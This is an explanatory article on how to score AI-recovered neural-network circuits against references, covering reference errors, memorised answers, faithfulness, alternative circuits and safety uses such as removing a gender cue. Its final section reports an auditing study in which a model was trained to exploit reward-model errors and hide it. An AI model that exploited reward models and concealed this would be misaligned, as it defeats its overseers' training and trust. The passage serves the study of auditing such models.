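Three people rated each description, and the majority decided. Gemini had the best descriptions on the benchmark but did by far the worst here. It often mistook a signal that accompanies the answer for a cause of it. This mistake is easy to make. For example, when researchers convert the last MLP block's output directly into scores for possible next tokens, the correct sum scores highly, but removing the block lowers the model's accuracy only from 100 to 99 percent.

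Head 1 in layer 16 carries information about the third number, but removing it alone does not lower accuracy because two stronger heads carry the same information. When both of those heads are switched off, removing head 1 cuts accuracy from 41 to 12 percent. Claude first proposed that head 1 was a main carrier of the third number, found that removing it alone had no effect, and correctly revised its answer to say that the head was a backup. A scorer has to decide whether "carries the third number" earns full credit or whether the description must also include "as a backup".

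With only ten components, these results say more about the kinds of mistakes agents make than about which model is best.

### Published explanations as an answer key

When a circuit comes from a known program, its components' roles are reliably known, but the circuit is unusually simple. The alternative is to test whether an agent can reproduce explanations that people have published for real models. In March 2026, another group built such an agent and tested it on six published circuits: IOI in GPT-2 Small and in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Greater-Than, acronyms, the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. The agent received each circuit's components, so this again tested whether it could identify their roles. It appeared competitive with the human analyses, but the group then found several problems with the comparison.

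Their measures include how accurately the agent describes each component and how accurately it assigns each component to a group with a shared function. They match each of the agent's groups with at most one published group, much like one-to-one matching of dictionary features, so splitting or merging groups loses credit even when the descriptions are right.

The IOI reference has 18 heads in six groups and leaves out the backup name movers. Suppose an agent reproduces it exactly, except that it splits the four S-inhibition heads into two pairs. Only one pair can match the published group, so the other two heads count as wrong and the accuracy is 16/18, or 0.89. If the agent instead merges the three duplicate token heads with the four induction heads, the merged group can match only one of the original groups. Matching it to the induction heads gives the highest accuracy, 15/18, or 0.83.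 Yet the two original groups send the same signal by different routes, so merging them reasonably describes their function. It is an error only if the reference is meant to distinguish the routes.

Descriptions can also include details that the reference doesn't cover. The agent concluded that one name mover head picks out the recipient of an action, and that it works only for people's names, not for companies or planets. The published role is to copy the recipient's name to the output, so a judge can't use it to mark the claim about companies right or wrong.

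### Errors in reference roles

Some disagreements came from the reference. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) analysed the Pythia IOI circuit, in which the reference role of head 6 in layer 2 is "previous token head". But the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) calls a head positional only if its strongest attention goes to the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. That cut-off is a convention from work on translation models, and the head might still attend to the previous token at the one place where the IOI circuit needs it. Even so, an agent that correctly reported the head's usual behaviour could lose credit.

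The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. Its reference describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object. The researchers checked all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. Five heads usually promoted a wrong object more than the correct one. Together, the heads might still fetch the correct object, since the model adds up their outputs, but the role doesn't describe every head.

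Later research can also improve on a published role. Wang and colleagues called head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small a negative name mover. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary web text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they ablated everything in the head except this mechanism, the head kept 76.9 percent of its effect. An agent's description of copy suppression would be closer to the truth than the original description, but a judge using the original might mark it down.

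The same mechanism can also help one model and hurt another. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 Small by lowering the score of the correct name but help Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name. It is therefore better to mark what a component does separately from how that affects the task.

Many heads have more than one role. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence in some contexts and the letters of an acronym in others. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) estimates from the weights alone how strongly heads in six models implement 20 relations, such as country to capital. It identifies heads that earlier studies had missed and finds that a single head tends to implement more relations in smaller models. If a reference gives each head only one role, a judge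 should ask what the head does on this task without assuming that is all it does.

### Memorised answers

An agent can also get credit for roles it read about during training. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about the IOI circuit, it listed the groups of heads with their positions and roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so memorisation would have been easy to miss.

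Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it could still guess an algorithm much like the published one. With so few well-studied circuits, an educated guess can be right quite often.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed the results with noise. They replaced each result with

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}.$$

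On IOI, the accuracy of the descriptions hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. The agent was therefore not simply reciting from memory, because noise would not have affected that. The results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the real pattern despite the noise.

AgenticInterpBench reduces this risk by leaving out IOI and using circuits whose component roles nobody had published. For the Llama case study, it uses a circuit published after the tested models' reported training cut-offs.

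### Evidence for a role

A scorer could avoid relying on published roles by testing each claim directly. The right test depends on how much the description claims. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence:

- Removing the head damages the task.
- A simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation.
- After an ablation, restoring the head's activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
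- Moving the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's computation.

The first three kinds of evidence supported a role for one head in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring its activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. To test whether the head selects addition or subtraction, Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head was therefore carrying something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

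Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth, the transfer test. Some of them may still select a computation, because the transfer test may miss real signals when the prompt gives explicit instructions. As a control, Quirke inserted a signal already known to specify a task. It raised success from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. For scoring, ablation and repair are enough evidence to credit the claim that the model needs a head while reading the prompt, but not the claim that the head selects addition.

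### Swapping the weights of two heads

The researchers who tested the six published circuits also proposed a score that doesn't use the published roles at all. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. They make two separate exchanges: one of the weights that determine where each head attends (QK), and one of the weights that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

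$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the exchange. It is zero when the probabilities don't change. The researchers measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They then scored each grouping by the average silhouette of its heads. A head's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to their own group and far from the others.

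| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Greater-Than is missing from the results because its reference puts all the attention heads in one group, and the silhouette can't be computed without a second group.

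The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, so the distance does capture something about function. But their scores are low, and almost zero on coloured objects. On three circuits, the agent's best run scored higher than the published groups, though choosing the best of several runs favours the agent. Matching against the published groups would count that run's differences from them as errors. On four circuits, runs that agreed more with the published groups tended to have higher silhouette scores, but this did not hold on IOI in Pythia.

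Two heads a small distance apart don't always share a function. If neither head affects the output much, exchanging them changes little, whatever their functions. Other heads can also compensate for the exchange. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small, two copy suppression heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads, because there was no longer a prediction for them to suppress.

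The test can fail in a more specific way when two heads are in the same layer. Suppose head D in the toy network attended exactly where C does, but suppressed the name that C copies. Swapping their attention weights would change nothing. Swapping what they write would make C the suppressor and D the copier, but the layer adds their outputs, so the total would stay the same. The distance between them would be zero even though they have opposite roles. GPT-2 Small has a name mover and a negative name mover in layer 10 with similar attention patterns. The other name movers were still closer to the layer 10 name mover than heads from other groups were, so the two layer 10 heads' attention must differ enough for the test to separate them.

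A large distance is also hard to interpret when the heads are in different layers, because the same job may require different weights at different depths. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows how much the type of swap can matter for whole layers. Copying one layer's weights over another's always changed the output at least as much as exchanging the two, and in Qwen3 8B the two tests differed on which layers were safest to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B, they led to about equally good choices. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for single heads.

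The weight-swap score also ignores descriptions. If an agent put the three name movers in one group and called them "name suppressors", it would get the same score as with the correct name. The test can help check a reference's groups before anyone uses them, but giving credit for roles still requires testing what the agent says each group does.

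## What a partial match says about behaviour

A recovered circuit that scores 80 percent against a reference may reproduce more or less than 80 percent of the full model's performance on the task. Researchers can check this by running the circuit alone and comparing its answers with the full model's. Some circuits contain most of the reference but fail at the task, and some circuits that differ a lot from one another do it equally well.

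### Overlap and faithfulness

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared node overlap with faithfulness in GPT-2 Small. They ran edge attribution patching on two tasks with published circuits and, for each task, took the smallest resulting circuit that contained at least 90 percent of the published nodes. The circuit for Greater-Than was 51 percent faithful, and the one for IOI was 0 percent faithful.

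A circuit can fail badly if it lacks a single important connection. On subject-verb agreement, the circuit from plain attribution patching at one point overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the integrated-gradients circuit did, but it performed much worse. Hanna and colleagues think it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which an overlap score counts the same as any other edge.

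One study compared circuits across eight tasks, measuring the overlap between each pair of circuits and running each circuit on the other's task. Overlap correlated with faithfulness on the other task at 0.87 for nodes and 0.86 for edges, but moderate overlap predicted little. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category ("gems" for diamonds) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 61 percent faithful on capitals, while the capital circuit was only 20 percent faithful on categories.

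No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both numbers. Hanna and colleagues tried recall, which depends on the direction of the comparison, but it made several pairs of tasks look more similar than they were. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require published circuits to include a score for every edge.

### Replacing part of a reference

Geng and colleagues measured how behaviour changes as a circuit moves away from its reference. They started with four published circuits and ten from InterpBench. From each, they removed some edges (or heads, for the acronym circuit) and added the same number from elsewhere in the model, usually making 30 different circuits for each amount replaced. Each edited circuit is the same size as its reference, so replacing 20 percent gives a precision and recall of 0.8.

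They then ran each circuit on 100 new prompts, replacing the values on all other connections with values from other prompts. The table gives the average percentage of answers that matched the full model's. On Greater-Than, any later year counted as correct. The last column gives the median of these averages across the InterpBench circuits.

| Share replaced | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym | InterpBench |
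|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 99.4 |
| One edge or head | 99.0 | 99.3 | 31.5 | 79.3 | 96.7 |
| 5% | 94.7 | 95.7 | 31.5 | – | 79.6 |
| 10% | 87.0 | 93.4 | 27.8 | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| 20% | 66.2 | 78.5 | 23.8 | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| 50% | 53.0 | 55.7 | 13.4 | 48.8 | 14.6 |
| 75% | 47.7 | 53.7 | 10.9 | 27.0 | 10.1 |

On IOI, a circuit that matched 80 percent of the reference agreed with the model on 66 percent of prompts. That figure overstates the circuit's performance because IOI scores level off near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing between the two names. Above that baseline, the circuit kept only a third of the reference's advantage.

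The InterpBench circuits lost agreement faster, but each percentage of edges replaced covers more edges than it would in the original circuits, because the outgoing rule had enlarged these references. In the reference that grew from 30 edges to 587, replacing 20 percent removes 117 edges, of which only about six would be on the original list, yet agreement fell to 58 percent. Another InterpBench circuit agreed with its model 90 percent of the time after losing three quarters of its edges. Perhaps that model gives the same answer to most inputs, in which case a broken circuit would often agree with it by chance.

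These losses are averages over arbitrary edits, and some of the loss may come from the added edges rather than the missing ones. A discovery algorithm is designed to keep the most important edges, so its circuits should usually perform better than edited circuits with the same overlap.

Some algorithms found circuits that scored higher agreement than a reference of the same size. On Docstring, circuits from the edge version of Subnetwork Probing averaged 37.2 percent agreement, compared with 34.0 for the reference. On seven of the ten InterpBench tasks, attribution patching with integrated gradients averaged 100 percent. But higher agreement doesn't make those circuits more accurate descriptions of the InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known from training.

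### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers could ignore overlap and simply choose the most faithful circuit, but Geng and colleagues found that this can also go wrong. They compared pairs of equally large circuits and called a pair misranked if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{and} \quad F(W) > F(B),$$

where $B$ is the better circuit and $W$ the worse one. $Q$ is agreement with the full model on new prompts, as in the table above. $F$ is faithfulness on a separate set of prompts, measured as the negative of the KL divergence from the full model's output.

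The next table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits that four algorithms found for the published tasks. Each column uses a different ablation to measure faithfulness but the same measurement of $Q$.

| Algorithm | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
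| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The first column is the fairest test because it and $Q$ both use values from other prompts. The other columns partly measure disagreement between two kinds of ablation, and the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. With values from other prompts, misranking was less common on InterpBench, at 2.5 to 16.2 percent depending on the algorithm. It also occurred among the edited circuits, which involved no algorithm, at 4.4 to 7.8 percent for the published tasks.

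Most of the errors in the first column were small, with the median misranked pair differing by 0.67 percentage points in agreement. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on most of these tasks that is two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by at least five points. Faithfulness is therefore unreliable for choosing between two similar circuits from the same algorithm, but it seldom ranks a much worse one higher when both measurements use this ablation. Using logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence barely changed the overall rate of misranking.

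Some misranking is expected because KL divergence depends on every output probability, while agreement depends only on the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues propose another cause, which they call *context distortion*. Ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement values.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the algorithms' circuits. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point in agreement, and faithfulness preferred the worse one on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they did the following:

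1. Group the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
2. Choose some groups at random and restore their values from the full model's normal run on the same prompt. Leave the other replacements in place.
3. Check whether faithfulness now prefers the better circuit, first on one set of prompts and then on the other.

Ten random choices of groups were made at each of five levels, from 80 percent of the groups down to 5 percent. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, choosing 5 percent of the groups was enough, and this typically restored the inputs to just one component.

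The reversals show that the rankings are sensitive to values outside the circuit. They are weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original errors, because each pair's ranking had up to 50 chances to reverse and there were no matched random controls. The same search might also reverse many correct rankings, especially between similar circuits.

### Different circuits for the same computation

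If a model can do a task in several ways, two methods may return different circuits that are both right. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such cases in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a repeated sequence. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeated the first five words. The correct output was the target.

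They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each model, with new prompts each time, and got 75 circuits. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
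|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

If two circuits of the same size have an overlap of $J$, each contains a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of the other. In the largest model, scoring a second run on the same kind of prompt against the first would therefore give a precision and recall of about 0.56. But circuits did about as well on another run's prompts as on their own, with average accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Most of the apparent error would come from treating one run's circuit as the only correct one.

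Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, but the edges found in only one condition helped with every kind of word. To test whether the models process rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point.

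The last column of the table shows that the intersection of several good circuits can perform poorly. Each run may find a different route for part of the computation, and the intersection then contains none of them. Keeping edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. A reference built from several runs should therefore keep the edges that most runs found, not just those that every run found.

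The circuits seem to share essential parts and differ in the routes between them. Removing any one circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to less than half a percent. If the model had contained a complete second circuit elsewhere, that circuit should have kept working.

Circuits recovered from words of different frequency are not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer frequency bands were 92 percent accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72 percent accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

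They also swapped the whole residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 percent of the time. This result adds little, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where they may simply transfer the answer.

The outgoing rule can hide these differences. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions from about 12 to 97 percent, so a circuit with most of its connections missing looked nearly perfect. The increase was smaller in the other models, down to 22 points in the smallest model.

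### Checking that the tests can detect a difference

The tests would also show no specialisation if they were too weak to detect it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that requires two different computations. One cue at the start of the prompt tells the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another tells it to answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten small transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLP blocks.

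In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, though they might miss a subtler one in a language model trained on ordinary text.

The main result also held for subject-verb agreement. Edges specific to one band helped on other bands 94 to 99 percent as much as on their own, and edges shared by most conditions kept nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

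All of these circuits consist of connections between whole components. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether features inside a component or token positions specialise. A head could therefore process rare and common words through different features and still appear in both circuits. They cite evidence of something similar in IOI, where a name mover head can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates.

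### How many circuits can be right

Researchers can list every possible circuit in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, each circuit had about 536 logic-gate interpretations that fitted its neurons' activations.

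They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for their variables in the network. They found 159 ways to assign the variables to neurons that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. Neither faithfulness nor intervention tests singled out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, each a circuit paired with an interpretation, rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to four. Real language models learn a huge number of tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from these networks. The count of 85 includes every circuit with perfect accuracy, even those with unnecessary parts, so some may be variants of the same mechanism. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations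 did not narrow the candidates to one.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit always has more than one interpretation, including the circuit itself, because an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail. Two descriptions at different levels of detail can therefore both be correct. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification.

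Méloux and colleagues also ask whether explanations need to be unique. If people want an explanation only to predict or control behaviour, several may work equally well. Scoring against a single reference is stricter, because any other explanation counts as at least partly wrong.

### Telling an error from an alternative

A circuit that overlaps little with another may be wrong, or it may work just as well. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from two ACDC runs on the same band had an overlap of 0.39 and worked equally well. Circuits of the same size from attribution patching with integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.28 with ACDC's. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the attribution patching circuits were only 2 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for ACDC's.

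The toy network shows how to distinguish the two cases. The reference is I→A, A→C and C→O. A method that returns I→B, B→C and C→O has a precision and recall of 1/3. If B does nothing, as in the original example, the method is wrong. But if B detects the repeated name as A does, and C needs the signal from only one of them, the recovered circuit is as good as the reference.

| Test | B does nothing | B is a second route |
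|---|---|---|
| Run the recovered circuit alone | fails | works |
| Ablate A in the full model | fails | works |
| Ablate B in the full model | works | works |
| Ablate A and B in the full model | fails | fails |

Ablating B alone gives the same result in both cases, so a scorer who tests only the disputed component can't tell them apart. The first two tests can, but B could pass both without contributing to the model's normal behaviour if it becomes active only when A is missing, like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. A scorer can check for this by comparing what B writes in a normal run with what it writes after A is ablated.

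Components outside an InterpBench reference have almost no influence on the model's output, so a method that returns one has almost certainly made a mistake. The same isn't true of published circuits, which may leave out components that matter. Even in InterpBench, training doesn't determine which edges the model uses between the correct components.

Real circuits can differ in hundreds of edges, too many to test one at a time. Scorers can test them in groups instead:

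- *Exchange the differences.* Start with the edges that the recovered circuit and the reference share. Add only the method's extra edges, then only the reference's missing ones, and compare both results with adding random edges. If both additions restore the behaviour and random edges don't, the two sets are probably substitutes.
- *Compare with random edits.* In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, IOI circuits that matched 80 percent of the reference averaged 66 percent agreement. A recovered circuit with the same overlap and 98 percent agreement must have made much better substitutions than those edits did.
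- *Repeat the search.* Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on different samples, keeping the edges that most of them find. An edge that appears only once could be noise or part of an alternative route, but it shouldn't count as a stable finding.
- *Change the inputs.* Run both circuits on kinds of prompt that the search didn't use. If they work equally well on the original prompts but not on the new ones, they are not equivalent.

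These tests should ablate individual edges. They are worth repeating with a second kind of ablation, because the choice of ablation often changes the ranking.

Two circuits can pass all of these tests and still reach their answers differently, because the tests measure only outputs. To compare the computations, a scorer needs interchange interventions on an intermediate variable, such as the repeated name in the toy example. If the answer changes as predicted in only one circuit, the other may be using different information.

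## Whether a partly correct circuit is useful for safety

One correct part of a circuit can be enough for safety researchers who want to find or remove a particular problem in a model, such as a classifier's reliance on gender when it should be judging someone's profession. But for researchers who want assurance that a model contains nothing harmful, a single missing mechanism can make the circuit inadequate, however accurate the rest of it is.

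Suppose a model contains five harmful mechanisms, and a method finds each one independently with probability 0.8. It finds at least one with probability $1 - 0.2^5 = 0.9997$, but all five with probability only $0.8^5 = 0.33$. The method is therefore much better at showing that the model has a problem than at showing that no problem remains.

### Unequal costs

F1 and similar scores fix the balance between missed and false components in advance, but their real costs depend on the use. Suppose a harmful behaviour depends on four components. A narrow circuit contains two of them and nothing else. A broad circuit contains all four, plus six that have nothing to do with the behaviour. If each missed component costs $c_m$ and each false one costs $c_f$, the totals are

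$$\text{cost(narrow)} = 2c_m, \qquad \text{cost(broad)} = 6c_f,$$

so the narrow circuit is better whenever $c_m$ is less than three times $c_f$.

| Use of the circuit | $c_m$ | $c_f$ | Cost of narrow | Cost of broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything in it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Give a person a list to check | 10 | 1 | 20 | 6 |

The narrow circuit has the higher F1 in both cases, 0.67 to 0.57. The penalties in the table are invented, but ablating a false component really can damage an unrelated ability, while a false component in a list only wastes the time of the person checking it. A benchmark that reports missed and false components separately lets users apply their own penalties. AgenticInterpBench builds one choice of penalties into its scoring by keeping the lower of two judges' marks for each description.

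The harm from errors in a recovered circuit doesn't always add up component by component, either. In the version of the toy network where B is a second route for the repeated name, ablating C stops the network from doing the task, while ablating A changes nothing. Yet a method that returned only C would have the same precision and recall as one that returned only A. For removing a behavior, it matters whether the recovered part is a bottleneck, which a single ablation can test.

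### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, showed that people can repair a classifier by editing its circuit. They trained a classifier on top of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then applied a method called SHIFT:

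1. Find a circuit of dictionary features that explains the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This circuit had 67 features.
2. Look at the texts on which each feature fires and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the person's profession. They judged 55 features irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

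They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows the percentage of outputs that matched the person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender. The last column gives the accuracy on profession for the worst of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
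| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50 percent of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the unwanted cue. Further training on the biased data didn't bring it back. Nobody had to know whether the 67 features were the complete circuit. However, Marks and colleagues needed balanced labels to measure how much of the cue remained, and SHIFT is meant for cases where such labels aren't available. Where labels exist, supervised features may allow better control than learned ones, as they did on IOI.

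The comparison with neurons may underrate them. Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. But their neurons were coordinates of the activations fed to the autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of hidden neurons are far smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

Their work on subject-verb agreement suggests why removal doesn't require a full explanation. Ablating only a few features destroyed the model's performance on the task, while a circuit needed several dozen nodes to reproduce most of it. For the version of the task in which a relative clause separates subject and verb, they kept only the strongest 86 nodes so that people could label them all. This circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, but it still contained two recognisable routes, one that detects the subject's number and promotes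 matching verbs, and one that carries the number to the end of the relative clause. A reader can learn something true about the model from this circuit, although it leaves most of the performance unexplained.

### What else a removal damages

The classifier performed only one task, so Marks and colleagues didn't need to consider side effects on other abilities. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured such side effects in five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions.

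For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then set each circuit to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

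A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit damages performance on that task no more than ablating another task's circuit does. The table gives results for two attribution methods, integrated gradients first and then RelP.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that are in the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
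| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Component circuits are therefore more stable across examples but less specific to the task, while neuron circuits are more specific but less stable. Component circuits for different tasks shared many components, mostly MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. This usually harmed performance on other tasks at least as much as on the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95 percent of its accuracy when its components were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25 percent.

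With integrated gradients, component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits for the same task from the two attribution methods had an overlap of only 0.23. A circuit for the wrong task could therefore match a component-level reference better than a circuit for the right task found by another method.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B. The average feature circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit. The two kinds were about equally specific. The average gap was 28.3 percent of normal accuracy for features, 29.7 percent for neurons and −0.2 percent for components.

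Even so, addition lost all of its accuracy when its own feature circuit was ablated, and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55 to 72 percent of theirs. But these four tasks also lost 26 to 31 percent on average when another task's circuit was ablated. The similarity between the two sets of science questions explains some of this, but not the loss on addition.

The tenfold difference in size is partly due to how Li and Subramani chose the units. They took 10 percent of all neurons, or about 24,000 per example, but only 10 percent of the features whose activation differed between a prompt and its corrupted version, or about 1,100 to 3,100. They also left the autoencoders' errors in place, and at one late layer these errors accounted for 53 percent of the variance. The features are a shorter list to ablate, but the comparison doesn't show that ablating the best 226 neurons would do less damage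 than ablating the 226 features.

The results for IOI differed from those for the other tasks. Ablating the 256 features in its circuit left the model's accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating the top features for each prompt reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. If a harmful behaviour had the same structure, removing the circuit averaged across prompts would not eliminate it.

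These findings held when the ablations used means instead of zeros. They may not hold for larger models, which might have enough capacity to keep tasks separate, or for tasks that take several steps.

### Finding a hidden objective

One correct part may also lead an auditor to a problem that nobody has described in advance. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors of reward models, which score answers during training in place of people. One document described a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward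 models.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to identify the cause of the strange behaviour and list more than 90 percent of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 | success |
| 2 | weights, training data, autoencoders | 31 | success |
| 3 | weights and training data, no autoencoders | 10 | success |
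| 4 | conversation only | more than 70 | failure |

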